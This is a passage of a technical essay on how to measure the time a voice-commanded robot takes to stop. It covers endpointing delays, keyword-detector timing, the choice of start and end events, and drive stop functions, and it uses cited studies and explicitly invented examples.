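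The whole interval matters for a different reason in surgery, where a spoken stop can be an ordinary way to position an instrument. Rogowski (2022), in *Scenario-Based Programming of Voice-Controlled Medical Robotic Systems*, describes a surgeon who tells a robot to move an endoscope, a camera inserted into the body, to the left. The surgeon often can't say in advance how far it should go, so they watch the screen and say "stop" when the view is right. If the endoscope were moving at 10 mm/s and stopped 1.3 s after the surgeon finished the word, it would travel up to 13 mm in that time. With practice, a surgeon could allow for a constant delay by speaking early, but a delay that varied between commands would be much harder to correct for.

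Voice control is one of several kinds of control that leave the surgeon's hands free. Allaf, Jackman and colleagues, in *Laparoscopic visual field*, compared it with a foot pedal for the AESOP surgical robot and found the pedal faster. *User interfaces for actuated scope maneuvering in surgical systems*, a review, reports that having to repeat voice commands considerably delays the camera's movement and puts surgeons off.

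One way to avoid the delay is to do without a stop command. Rogowski describes a proposal by Zinchenko and colleagues in which the length of the movement depends on how long the surgeon draws out the word, so a long "le-e-eft" moves the endoscope further than a short "left". This requires a recogniser that reports individual speech sounds as they arrive, which standard software does not always allow. It also works only for short movements, because nobody can hold a vowel for very long.

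## The component view: a latency figure for each stage

Robot-learning researchers train a robot's software on data instead of programming each movement by hand. Their papers usually report a separate latency for each stage between command and motion, measured from the stage's input to its output. In the invented trial above, researchers who timed the recogniser and the language model would report 0.20 s and 0.50 s, a total of 0.70 s out of the 1.80 s between word end and standstill. Researchers still have good reasons to measure each stage separately.

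### The case for timing stages

Timing each stage separately shows engineers which one to improve. Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025), in *Conversations with Andrea*, describe a humanlike robot that spent six days in a German car museum, where visitors pressed a button and talked to it. Nine of the 44 visitors they interviewed wanted faster replies. The robot's logs gave median times of 0.97 s for transcribing the visitor's speech, 1.34 s for ChatGPT's answer, 0.91 s for producing the voice and 2.21 s for animating the lips. The total of 5.43 s would not have shown that the lip animation took much longer than the language model. The team later replaced the lip animation software.

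The slow part can also lie between the programs. Maluleke, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Social Humanoid*, built a system that lets a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, respond to a person's movements with a handshake, a wave or a hug. It involves no speech. They timed each stage from the camera image to the command sent to the robot, with 200 measurements:

| Stage | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) |
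|---|---|---|
| Capturing and sending the camera image | 104.4 | 120.4 |
| Estimating the person's pose | 79.4 | 115.6 |
| Generating the robot's motion | 103.2 | 118.2 |
| Low-level control | 21.1 | 22.0 |
| Total | 308.1 | 376.2 |

Within the first stage, sending the image over Wi-Fi and waiting for the server to take it in took a median of 52.7 ms. The neural network that generates the motion took 50.4 ms. A better network connection could therefore save about as much time as a faster model. The totals are less informative than the stages because they are sums of the rows above them, and the sum of the stages' percentiles is not generally the percentile of the total time.

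Stage timings are also easy to reproduce because they don't require a robot or clear floor space. *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025), which describes voice control for industrial robots, used a script that sent 50 written commands to a language model ten times each and timed the code the model produced. Another laboratory could repeat the test overnight with the same script.

Finally, testers can give every model exactly the same input, which is hard to do when people speak to a moving robot, although a fair comparison still takes care. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* compares two ways of connecting ChatGPT to a simulated mobile robot. ROSGPT, an existing package, passes requests through a small web server, while a new program contacts OpenAI directly. The researchers used 20 commands spoken in a quiet room and timed the speech service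 and the language model separately, but they list only the model's times. In their table, the new program averages 1.18 s with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.76 s with GPT-4, and ROSGPT averages 1.28 s.

The speed advantage over ROSGPT is uncertain. The paper's text assigns the 1.18 s and the 1.28 s to the opposite systems, and the 20 individual times for the new program with GPT-3.5 Turbo average 1.10 s, which matches neither. One of those 20 replies took 3.62 s, and that reply alone could account for much of a difference this small. The difference in accuracy is clearer, with the new program interpreting all 20 commands correctly and ROSGPT interpreting 14 correctly.

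### Four language models in charge of a humanoid

Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA, a research institute in Stuttgart, ran a larger comparison in which four language models directed a humanoid robot. Each model received the same script of 100 typed commands. The prompt contained five safety rules, such as stopping when a person came within 0.5 m, and the models had to query simulated sensors before moving the robot. Each model completed the script five times with the whole conversation in its prompt and five times with only the latest 20 messages and a summary of the rest, for a total of 500 commands per model in each condition.

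| Model | Full history: median (95th percentile), s | Shortened history: median (95th percentile), s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 (13.0) | 3.7 (not given) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 (8.5) | 4.5 (not given) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 (9.9) | 4.5 (9.3) |
| qwen3:8b, run locally | 1.26 (1.66) | 1.81 (2.40) |

The local model's times were the shortest and varied the least, probably in part because it did not depend on a network or a shared service. GPT-4o-mini had a lower median than the other two cloud models but a higher 95th percentile. If GPT-4o-mini's times replaced the 0.50 s of model processing in the invented trial, the base would travel 5.45 m after word end at the median and 14.05 m at the 95th percentile. With the local model's median, it would travel 2.31 m.

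These distances are only illustrations, because no robot moved in the timed sessions. They also depend on how Bajrami and colleagues measured time, which was from the completion of one command to the completion of the next. That interval includes every exchange with the simulated sensors and any wait after a provider refused a request for exceeding its usage limit. It ends when the model has finished its whole response, including the closing text, while on a real robot the instruction to stop could go out earlier. A plain "stop" might also need fewer sensor checks than a request to move.

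Those two moments can be far apart. In an early run with Gemini, with a person nearby and the camera disconnected, the model called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its response. As the benchmark measures time, that command would never have ended, even though the first call to stop presumably went out near the beginning. The robot would have been stationary but unable to respond to anything else. Bajrami and colleagues then limited the models to 20 function calls per command.

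Prompt caching made a large difference to latency. The models keep no memory between requests, so the software has to resend the conversation each time. With caching, the provider stores its processing of the parts that do not change. All the cloud figures in the table come from runs with caching on. In an earlier run without it, Claude's median with the full history was 48.3 s instead of 4.9 s, and it rose from 17.6 s early in the session to 85.0 s towards the end. Usage limits may have caused some of that delay. A robot with this set-up would have responded more slowly the longer it worked, which a test of a few commands would miss.

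Speed also has to be weighed against how reliably the model follows the safety rules. With the full history, the local model, which was the fastest of the four, broke the rules 156 times in its 500 commands. GPT-4o-mini broke them 19 times and Claude 4 times. Gemini, the slowest, never broke them.

Bajrami and colleagues describe even the fastest model as an order of magnitude slower than the 500 ms they allow for reacting to a disconnected camera. That overstates the gap for the local model, whose median is about two and a half times that limit. Their conclusion still holds, because certified protective stops react within milliseconds. They recommend that simple on-board monitors handle everything urgent and that language models make only the decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation.

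### A separate route for fixed commands

Birr, Bärmann and colleagues divide ordinary commands in a similar way on the humanoid ARMAR-7 in *Balancing Responsiveness, Reliability, and Flexibility in Natural-Language Robot Interaction*. Their software first compares each transcript with a list of sentence patterns, such as "bring me" followed by an object. If one matches, the robot carries out the corresponding action at once. Otherwise, the transcript goes to a language model.

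A spoken "stop" suits the first route well because its wording hardly varies. The benchmark above suggests that avoiding a cloud model could save several seconds, but Birr and colleagues give no timings of their own. Their design also has states in which a command may not take the fast route, and timing the pattern matcher alone would not show them. When the language model has asked the user a question, the next utterance goes straight to the model so that an answer is not matched as a command. The robot also reacts to commands only while its attention is active, and that state ends after a period of silence or when the robot begins to speak. The software has special handlers for some short utterances, which might cover "stop", but the paper does not list them.

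### What happens between and after the stages

A stage's latency figure starts when the stage receives its input, so it leaves out any time a command spends waiting beforehand. According to the published pseudocode, the simulated robot in the ROSGPT comparison listens, interprets and acts in a loop. During a turn, the program does not listen again until the robot has reached the requested angle, so someone who said "stop" halfway through would have to wait for the turn to finish. That wait would be in addition to the language model's latency of about 1.2 s. The program also recognises only two kinds of command, to move and to rotate.

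Network faults can hold up a command in the same way. During the evaluation in *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025), people interrupted a talking robot 121 times in about 207 minutes. In one session, an abnormal delay in the online speech service kept the robot from detecting speech for 35 seconds, and it missed all five interruptions made in that time. A latency test of the service on an ordinary day would probably not have shown this delay.

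Some delays are deliberate. Maluleke and colleagues' system can delay each batch of movements by 133 ms to smooth the motion, and can add another 100 ms to compensate for an uneven network. With both options on, the median total rises from 308 to 541 ms. The paper reports both totals, but its introduction gives only the lower one.

Smoothing filters cause a less visible delay. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (November 2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team reports that some filters take less than 0.01 ms to compute but delay the robot's motion by more than 200 ms. The paper draws on more than 200,000 hours of data from people steering robots remotely. The team concludes that engineers should measure the time from command input to actual motion instead of the software's running time.

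A filter can run quickly and still cause a long delay. Suppose a controller receives 50 speed commands a second and smooths them by averaging the latest 21. Computing the average takes almost no time. But when the first command for zero speed arrives, the average still includes 20 older commands to keep moving, and it reaches zero only after another 20 zeros have arrived, 0.4 s later. A base travelling at 1.0 m/s that followed the average exactly would roll another 20 cm.

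The team's formula for the whole delay makes a further point that applies to stopping:

total delay = transmission + processing + slowest body part + video

The third term is the response time of the slowest part the task requires, because a humanoid has not stopped if its arms freeze at once but its base keeps rolling. In the team's experience, the slowest part is most often the gripper, the waist or the base. The video term matters only when the operator is watching through a camera.

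The evidence for the filter delays is thin, because the team states them as observations and gives no table of measurements. Its experiment on the effects of delay is better documented. Operators in a simulation took about 13 s on average to bring a robot hand to a 2 cm target, and about 26 s when the researchers added 200 ms of delay. Much of the extra time came from overshooting and correcting. A stop is a single command with no chance to correct, so the doubling would not apply directly to stopping.

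*CoEvolve* (2026), in which two humanoids carry a load together, provides the clearest case of motion continuing after fast stop messages. In one test, the software requested a 0.25 m movement at 0.5 m/s and triggered a stop when the load had moved 0.19 m. It finished sending the stop message to both robots in 0.74 ms, and they picked it up within about another 14 ms. The load then travelled a further 0.47 m. At 0.5 m/s, the two message delays account for about 7 mm of that.

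Gradual braking probably explains part of the rest. Slowing evenly from 0.5 m/s to zero over 1.5 s, the length of the speed ramp in the test, would take 0.375 m. The paper does not identify what caused the remaining 10 cm or so. The test was a single run, so it cannot show how far the robots usually overshoot, but it does show that a load can end up more than twice as far away as intended even when two component latencies are excellent.

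Timing stages separately is reasonable when the aim is to compare components. A designer choosing between two language models needs the models' own times, because adding the same braking time to both would make the difference harder to see. The designer does need the whole interval to decide how much clear floor a robot requires. Ding and colleagues measured a median of 2.18 s between the cue and standstill. A designer can use that figure to estimate how long that robot keeps moving after a person sees a reason to stop it, but not to tell whether a faster recogniser or stronger brakes would help more. *Voice Agents* makes a similar case for separate measurements in speech systems, where a single latency or success score can hide important differences.

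The reply fails when an author presents a stage time as the robot's response time. The two kinds of measurement are also more useful together. If researchers time the stages and the halt in the same trials, on clocks checked against each other, they can subtract the stage times from the total time to the halt and find any delay they hadn't thought to time.

### How often robot-learning papers time a halt

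Of 16 robotics papers from 2025 and 2026 whose timing and stopping results were checked, only the OpenZilo study by Ding and colleagues reports the time from a person's command to a verified standstill. Eight of the others are *Social Humanoid*, *LMPVC and Policy Bank*, the ROSGPT comparison, the Fraunhofer benchmark, and the studies of the museum robot, ARMAR-7, conversational interruptions and remote steering. *CoEvolve* reports a stopping distance, but software triggered that stop. The selection favoured papers about stopping, interruption or delay, so command-to-standstill times are probably even rarer in robot learning as a whole.

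Three of the remaining six papers score stops as successes or failures. Liu and colleagues score their humanoid's emergency stops this way, and *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) does the same for a robot model that should cancel its action when a user interrupts. That model processes input in one-second blocks, so a command spoken early in a block might wait most of a second before the model acts on it. A success rate does not measure this delay.

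A humanoid that tries to halt in mid-stride can fall over, though, so stopping successfully matters more than stopping quickly. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) uses one network to stop the robot and another to judge whether stopping is safe at that moment. On a Unitree G1, under conditions unlike those in training, 96.4% of stops succeeded, and the system wrongly approved 3.89% of unsafe stops. The training also rewarded prompt stopping. It would be useful to add a stopping time to these results, but that figure alone could favour a robot that stopped quickly by falling.

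Other papers time events related to a halt, but not the halt itself. *Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) lets a robot arm start work before the speaker has finished the instruction, and reports that the mean time for a whole task fell from 60.5 to 49.7 s. *Athena* (2026) presents a tracked rescue robot with a wireless emergency stop. Its developers switched the stop 1,000 times in each of five settings, including through a building wall, and timed how long the power took to come back on after they released it. This gave a cleaner measure of the radio link, because the voltage takes a while to fall after a cut, but it leaves out how long the robot keeps rolling. In *DuplexAct* (2026), which tests speech models without a robot, "stop" means that the model stops talking, and the time runs from the start of the user's interruption to the end of the model's turn.

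*Mirror Eyes* (2025) covers the human part of the interval. Its 33 participants watched a robot make mistakes and said "stop" when they noticed one. On average, they spoke 5.09 s after the robot's software began the action for errors in the first step of a task, and 15.17 s after for errors in the second step. These are not reaction times, because they include the period before the mistake became visible. They end with the person's command, when the robot's stopping time would begin.

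## Where the clock should start

A command takes time to say, so researchers who all time a robot from "the command" may still start the clock at different moments. In the invented trial above, the robot travels 40 cm between the beginning and end of the word "stop". The table compares these two start events with three others that appear in published figures.

| Start event | Extra time it includes, compared with the next row | Who can observe it | How it can mislead |
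|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | The person's reaction | The experimenter | People may react faster to an expected cue than to a real hazard |
| Utterance onset | Saying the command | Anyone with a sound recording | A long phrase makes the robot look slow |
| Word end | The wait for silence | Anyone with a sound recording | A detector that responds mid-word has a negative delay |
| Endpoint decision | Transcribing the words and deciding to stop | Someone with the speech software's logs | The wait for silence disappears |
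| Stop signal | – | Someone with access to the controller | All the speech processing disappears |

A time from the cue shows how long the robot keeps moving after a person has a reason to stop it, which is why Ding and colleagues measured a median of 2.18 s from the cue but 1.32 s from word end. Outside a laboratory, though, there is seldom a record of when the hazard appeared. A time from the stop signal is useful for checking the brakes. Neither time is much help in judging how quickly a robot responds to speech, because the first depends partly on how alert the person was and the second leaves speech out. The clock should therefore start at the beginning of the command, the end of the command, or the endpoint decision.

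### The wait for silence

Endpointing software divides sound into short frames (40 ms in some systems) and labels each one as speech or silence. It counts consecutive silent frames, and when the count reaches a set limit, it treats the speaker as finished.

The real wait can be longer than the limit. C, Durai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving endpoint detection in end-to-end streaming ASR for conversational speech*, describe a common type of recogniser that transcribes speech as it arrives. For each frame it produces either a piece of text or a blank, and a long enough run of blanks counts as silence. But the text often appears later than the sound it belongs to. This delay can leave a run of blanks in the middle of a sentence, so the software cuts the speaker off. Late text can also appear among the blanks after the speaker has finished, which restarts the count. Adding a separate speech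 detector raised the share of endpoint decisions that were correct to within 200 ms from 34% to 75%.

A shorter limit cuts speakers off more often in ordinary conversation. *Next-Turn* reports tests on recordings that deliberately included many pauses, in which a fixed limit of 320 ms cut speakers off in 60% of utterances and a limit of 640 ms did so in 27%. The best model in the same tests, which predicts how soon the speaker will resume, decided 371 ms after the end of speech on average and cut off 5% of utterances. Sharon, A and colleagues (2026), in *Less can be More*, report a similar trade-off on English telephone calls, with a median delay of 400 ms and 7.8% false alarms. Their software needs 320 ms of sustained evidence before it decides, so most of the delay comes from the decision rule.

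Even when the median wait is short, some waits can be much longer. Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Endpointer for Spoken Dialogue using Neural Audio Codecs and Label-Delayed Training*, tuned several endpointers to a median wait of 160 ms. One in ten waits exceeded 480 to 560 ms, depending on the version, and the endpointers cut off 7% to 12% of turns. At 1.0 m/s, a robot that waited 560 ms would travel 56 cm before its software began to interpret what the person said.

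A time that starts at the endpoint decision leaves out all of this waiting, and papers don't always call that starting point the endpoint decision. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) used a test program that sent recordings to commercial speech services, told each service when the recording had ended, and timed the wait for the last message. The paper states that this excludes endpointing. Even so, one wait in ten was longer than 1.2 s for the slowest models. A robot listening through a live microphone has no test program to tell it that the speaker has finished, so its wait for silence would add to that time.

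Other definitions leave it unclear whether the clock starts at the last word. *WhisperPipe* (2026) reports an average of 229 ms from the arrival of the last frame of a "spoken segment" to the finished text, compared with 1,213 ms for a simpler design. If a silence detector decides where segments end, the last frame may arrive well after the last word. Authors can remove the doubt by stating which delays a figure includes. *Growing One's AI Tools* (2026), which describes a speech-translation tool, counts the configured wait for silence together with recognition and translation, and reports medians between 1.5 and 2.5 s in four sessions. It also warns against comparing these figures with those from an earlier study of the tool, which left out the wait.

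The endpoint decision is a poor start event because the speech software determines when it happens. A designer could double the silence limit without changing the published time. The decision is still worth logging, because it shows how much of the delay a designer could remove by changing one setting.

### Detectors that respond before the word ends

Starting the clock at the end of the word avoids that problem, since the speaker determines when the word ends. It also removes differences in speaking rate, which matter when laboratories compare results. If the software waits for the end of the word, someone who takes 0.6 s to say "stop" instead of 0.4 s adds 0.2 s to a time measured from onset. Commands in different languages can also differ in length. Ding and colleagues' participants spoke Mandarin, so comparing times from onset for the robot in that study and one that responds to English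 would partly compare the two words.

Starting the clock at the end of the word is difficult because some software responds before then. In *Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device*, Warlewski, Czeczko and colleagues (2026) tested small keyword detectors on ten words, including "stop". Detectors that processed the sound continuously responded on average 116 to 167 ms before the word ended, because they had already processed enough of it to distinguish it from the others. Versions that processed the sound only once a second responded 550 to 601 ms after the word ended.

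Those averages are partly calculated. For the versions that check once a second, Warlewski and colleagues added the computing time to a 500 ms wait, the midpoint between the shortest wait, when a word ends just before a check, and the longest, when it ends just after one. A response could come up to half a second earlier or later than the average. The figures also cover all ten words together, so they don't show exactly when a detector would respond to "stop".

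A negative delay is a valid result. It means the detector responded before the word ended, but detectors that respond this early usually make more mistakes. Jose, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Latency Control for Keyword Spotting*, also measured delay from the end of the word and allowed negative values. Their detectors for "Amazon" tended to wait for some of the sound after the word, because it made them more accurate. The researchers could train a detector to respond earlier, but beyond a certain point it made more mistakes. Similarly, a stop detector that responds after "sto-" might also respond when somebody says "story".

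Endpointing researchers treat early responses differently because interrupting a speaker is a fault in conversation. Sharon and colleagues record a decision up to 50 ms early as a delay of zero and anything earlier as a false alarm. Udupa and colleagues leave negative delays out of their latency figures and count them as cut-offs. For a stop command, either rule would penalise a robot for responding early, which is what a person in its path wants. Leaving out negative delays would also remove the fastest trials and make the robot look slower than it is.

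Timing from the onset of the word avoids negative latencies. If "stop" lasts 400 ms and a detector responds 150 ms before the word ends, the latency from onset is 250 ms. For a slower detector that responds 200 ms after the word ends, it is 600 ms. The robot is moving throughout both intervals.

### Choosing between onset and word end

ISO 13855 doesn't cover voice devices, but it gives some guidance. Its overall system response time starts at actuation, which for a speech system could mean the moment when software recognises the word. Its narrower "response time" starts earlier, at the event that leads to actuation. For a light curtain, that event is a body entering the beams. The nearest counterpart for a microphone is the sound of the command, though this is an inference from the standard and concerns only the start event.

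Under ISO's definition, the time for a light curtain starts when a body reaches the beams, not when the person decides to walk through them. By the same reasoning, the event leading to actuation of a spoken stop is not the hazard that makes somebody shout, such as a child stepping into the robot's path. Starting the clock at the hazard would treat the person who shouts as part of the device.

The definition doesn't say whether a 0.4 s sound "occurs" when it begins or when it ends. Warlewski and colleagues' detectors can recognise a word before it is complete, which weakens the case for starting the clock at word end. ISO also defines response time as a maximum, and starting at onset gives the larger figure, so onset is the more cautious choice for a safety calculation.

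Researchers comparing robots should report stopping time from both the onset and the end of the spoken word. Suppose one robot stops 0.5 s sooner than another when timed from onset. If the difference disappears when timed from word end, the first robot probably had a shorter command, and a designer could gain the same half-second by changing the other robot's command word. If the difference remains, it comes from the software or the brakes. Reporting both times would also help show whether a very short time from word end came from a fast detector or from a speaker who drew the word out.

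Researchers should give both times for each trial, so that readers can work out how long each command lasted. Readers can't separate the wait for silence from the computing that follows using these two times alone, so researchers also need to state the silence limit and, if they have the logs, the time of the endpoint decision.

### Finding the start and end of a word

People mark word boundaries by listening to a recording while looking at a display of the sound, and they don't agree exactly. *Where Words Begin and End* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites a test in which four transcribers of recorded conversations chose exactly the same point for 43% of word boundaries and were 26 ms apart on average. For *FuseAlign* (2026), three annotators practised together first to agree on one convention. Any two of them still placed only 64% of boundaries within 25 ms of each other, and 86% within 50 ms.

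Forced alignment automates the work. The program takes the recording and a transcript and finds the times at which the words best fit the sound. The Montreal Forced Aligner, a widely used example, assigns each 10 ms of the recording to a speech sound and places a boundary where one speech sound changes to the next. Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested it in *FA-Bench* and found an average error at word boundaries of 21.8 ms on clean read speech and 30.2 ms on degraded versions of the same recordings. Some of these researchers work for a company that sells a competing aligner, so they had no obvious reason to understate its errors.

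Other aligners use speech recognisers that are trained to get the order of characters right, but not their timing. Zolkepli found that one of these placed the start of a word a median of 33 ms late and the end 26 ms early. For words that begin with a hissing sound, like the "s" of "stop", it placed the start 41 ms late. Using that aligner would make the robot seem about 40 ms faster when timed from the start of the word and, if the typical error applied, 26 ms slower when timed from the end.

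Larger errors arise when researchers take the times directly from a speech recogniser. Chu and colleagues found that word times from Whisper, the recogniser family that Ding and colleagues used for transcription, were about 150 ms early, while those from several commercial services were more than 50 ms late. Compressing a recording can also shift the times. When Zolkepli converted speech to MP3 at the sampling rate used for telephone calls, the speech in every recording was delayed by 138 ms.

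Whether such errors matter depends on the robot. An error of 40 ms is about 3% of the 1.32 s that Ding and colleagues measured from the end of the word, but almost a fifth of the 210 ms that Xiao and Cossovich measured for their small arm. An uncorrected MP3 shift would be about two-thirds of that 210 ms.

The command "stop" is a single word, so it has silence on both sides. Chu and colleagues point out that the usual evaluation of the Montreal aligner skips the first and last boundaries of each utterance, which are the only two that "stop" has. In their own tests on clean speech, the aligner placed word ends 14 ms into the following silence.

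The final "p" is a further problem. To say it, a speaker closes the lips, which makes a short silence, and may then release them with an audible puff of air. Marking the end of the word at the closure or at the puff could give times several hundredths of a second apart, and neither would be wrong. Authors should say which point they used and have a second person mark some of the recordings, so that readers can see how much the two disagree.

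### Repeated and longer commands

People in a hurry rarely say one clear "stop" and then fall silent. The next table shows how much the start event matters when they say something else. It assumes that a keyword detector responds 0.40 s after the word "stop" begins and that the robot comes to rest 0.60 s later (0.10 s for the signal and 0.50 s for braking). All the timings are invented.

| Command | Time to standstill from the first sound (s) | From the end of the "stop" that worked (s) | From the last sound (s) |
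|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Stop, stop, stop", with the first missed | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| "Please stop the arm" | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| "Robot, stop" | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Stop" shouted for 0.80 s | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the robot comes to rest just as the person finishes the third "stop". An author who timed from the end of the utterance would report a stopping time of zero, even though the robot had missed a command and travelled well over a metre. With repeated commands, the clock should start at the onset of the first "stop" and keep running, whichever word the software recognised. The time from the recognised word is still useful for judging the detector, but the author should say how many words came before it.

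This rule also removes the need to decide which "stop" the robot responded to. Jose and colleagues note that a slow detector can lead people to repeat the keyword while they wait, so a second "stop" doesn't prove that the software missed the first. Scoring rules for keyword detectors can credit a response to the wrong word. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026), for example, counts a word as detected if the response comes after the word begins and no more than 0.5 s after it ends. When someone repeats a word quickly, a response to the second can fall within the period allowed for the first.

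Repeating the command can also make the robot itself slower to stop. The software in *Multilingual Query-by-Example Keyword Spotting with Metric Learning and Phoneme-to-Embedding Mapping* (2023) suppresses further detections for 1 s after each one, to avoid counting a word twice. If the robot's controller rejected or lost the first stop command, a similar detector would ignore any repeat during that second.

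Repeated commands cause a worse problem for software that waits for silence. In the second row, the gaps between the words last only 0.2 s, so a half-second silence timer would not run out until after the third word. With the timings of the original invented trial, the robot would come to rest 3.40 s after the first sound, compared with 2.20 s if the person had said "stop" only once. Such a robot keeps moving for longer when people repeat the command more urgently. Timed from the end of the last word, both stops take 1.80 s.

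A recording of "Please stop the arm" should be marked at the start of "please", the end of "stop" and the end of "arm". A keyword detector can act on the second word, while a system that controls several devices may need the fourth to identify which one to stop. If the instructions require the full phrase, its length is part of the design and should count toward the robot's time. If a participant adds "please" out of politeness, the software didn't cause the delay, but the robot still moves while the person says it. Timing from the first sound keeps the two cases comparable, and timing from the end of "stop" measures the software's performance.

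A wake word is a name or phrase that a person must say before the robot will listen. Saying its name is one way to get the attention of Birr and colleagues' humanoid. If the robot needs its name first, the clock should start at the name. In the fourth row, starting at "stop" instead would leave out 0.60 s. Researchers should test the robot both while it is attentive and after its attention has lapsed, because a person in danger won't know which state it is in.

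The time needed to recognise the wake word can also vary. *Progressive Voice Trigger Detection* (Sigtia, Bridle and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector built for Apple that accepts clear wake words at once but uses the words that follow to decide unclear ones. Delaying the decision for 3% of genuine wake words reduced the proportion missed by 66%. That is an excellent trade-off for a voice assistant, but on a robot the extra delay would fall on unclear commands, and people may well speak less clearly in an emergency.

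A shout often stretches the vowel. In the last row of the table, the detector responds before the shout ends, so the time from word end falls from 0.60 to 0.20 s, although the robot stops no sooner after the shout begins. The end of a shout is also harder to mark in a room that echoes. Time from onset is therefore the safer main figure for shouted commands, with a small allowance if the speaker is far away, since sound takes about 29 ms to travel 10 m. The alignment errors given above come mostly from read, conversational and telephone speech, so researchers who test shouts should mark at least some of them by hand.

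## Where the clock should stop

After a spoken "stop", a robot may be motionless with its motors on, or still rolling with no motor power. The result of a trial therefore depends on whether it ends when the robot comes to rest or when the motors lose their torque. In ISO 13855, the end point is instead when the intended risk reduction is achieved, which may not coincide with either event.

### The case for each end event

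Standstill is what the person who said "stop" wanted, and anyone with a camera can check it. It also applies to every kind of stop, including a zero-speed command that leaves the motors on. But sensors always record some movement, so the author has to decide how much movement still counts as standstill.

Torque removal is easier to record because it is an electrical event with a definite time. It also matters to anyone who has to free a trapped hand or reach into the gripper, since a motionless robot with its motors on can move again as soon as software sends a new command. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from a motor drive's documentation, describes the function that removes torque as a way to help prevent an unintended start-up, not to stop a motor. The time of torque removal therefore shows when the motors can no longer restart the robot, but it can be a poor guide to when the robot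 stopped moving.

The intended risk reduction depends on the designer's goal, and dangerous parts may still be moving when it is achieved. For example, ISO defines a safety function called speed and separation control, which keeps a machine far enough from people by changing its speed or path. An arm that swings away from a person may meet this requirement without stopping. This criterion suits decisions about where to place a light curtain, because the aim there is to prevent injury.

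It suits a published spoken-stop time less well, because readers can't see the end event in a recording and two designers could set different levels of risk for the same robot. If the designer of the invented base above considered it harmless below 0.25 m/s, the clock would stop 0.125 s before standstill, with 1.6 cm left to travel, so the choice would hardly affect the result. But a base that slowed to 0.25 m/s and kept driving would also achieve the designer's aim, although the person who said "stop" would consider it a failure.

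Standstill is the best main endpoint for timing spoken stops. Authors with access to the drives should report the time of torque removal separately, because the two events don't always happen in the same order.

### How drives stop a motor

A drive is the electronic unit that supplies a motor with current. IEC 61800-5-2, *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), covers the safety functions built into drives. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches three of them to the stop categories: safe torque off to category 0, safe stop 1 to category 1 and safe stop 2 to category 2.

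With safe torque off (STO), the drive stops supplying the power that produces torque, though its own supply voltage can stay on. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* classes this as a non-controlled stop. If no brake acts, the time the motor takes to come to rest depends on the load, friction and outside forces such as gravity.

With safe stop 1 (SS1), the drive slows the motor under power and then switches to STO. Synapticon's *Safe stop functions*, an explanation by a drive manufacturer, describes two versions:

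- SS1-t removes torque after a fixed time, whether or not the motor has stopped. It needs no sensor on the motor.
- SS1-r checks that the motor slows at a minimum rate, and removes torque once the speed has stayed below a threshold for a set time. It needs a sensor. If the motor breaks the limit on its deceleration, the drive removes torque early, according to SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-r*.

Safe stop 2 (SS2) slows the motor in the same way but keeps it powered. The drive then switches to safe operating stop (SOS), in which the motor holds its position. SOS checks that the position stays within a small window and the speed stays below a limit. If either check fails, the drive removes torque.

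A timer alone is weak evidence that the motor has stopped. According to Schneider Electric's *SS1*, the motor may even accelerate until the time runs out if deceleration monitoring is switched off. The manual for a Lenze drive describes a more ordinary problem. If the motor slows too gradually for the time allowed, the drive removes torque while the motor is still turning, and the motor coasts to a stop.

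### The order reverses

In the invented trial, the base makes a category 1 stop and loses torque 0.20 s after standstill.

Now suppose the same base makes a category 0 stop. It loses power 2.05 s after the cue, while moving at 1.0 m/s, and its mechanical brakes slow it at an average of 2.5 m/s². Braking takes 1.0 / 2.5 = 0.40 s, so the base reaches standstill at 2.45 s, and it travels 1.0² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m while braking. Measuring only to torque removal, at 2.05 s, would make the stopping time 0.40 s too short and the stopping distance 0.20 m too short.

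The table adds a category 2 stop and a category 1 stop whose timer is too short. In the latter, the drive removes torque 0.40 s after braking begins, while the base is still moving at 0.2 m/s. The base has no mechanical brake in this case and coasts to rest, decelerating at 0.5 m/s².

| Type of stop | Word end to torque removal (s) | Word end to standstill (s) | Travel after torque removal (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
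| Category 0 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| Category 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Category 1, timer too short | 1.70 | 2.10 | 0.04 |
| Category 2 | never | 1.80 | – |

Stopping the clock at torque removal makes the category 0 stop look 0.70 s faster than the ordinary category 1 stop, although it reaches standstill only 0.10 s sooner. The error is more serious for the badly timed stop, which looks 0.30 s faster than the ordinary category 1 stop but brings the base to rest 0.30 s later. An engineer who set the timer by torque removal would make the robot take longer to stop.

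### Defining standstill

To apply the earlier definition of standstill, researchers have to choose a speed threshold, a dwell time (how long the speed must stay below the threshold) and which parts of the robot must be still. Drives that use SS1-r already apply a threshold and a dwell time to each motor, and researchers can do the same for the whole robot.

The threshold allows for sensor noise. Its exact value makes little difference on a robot that brakes firmly. The invented base slows from 0.05 m/s to zero in 0.025 s, so a threshold of 0.05 m/s would end the measurement only 0.025 s early. But a speed threshold can miss a slow drift. An arm that sinks at 5 mm/s might stay below the threshold and still drop 5 cm in 10 s, so SOS also limits the change in position.

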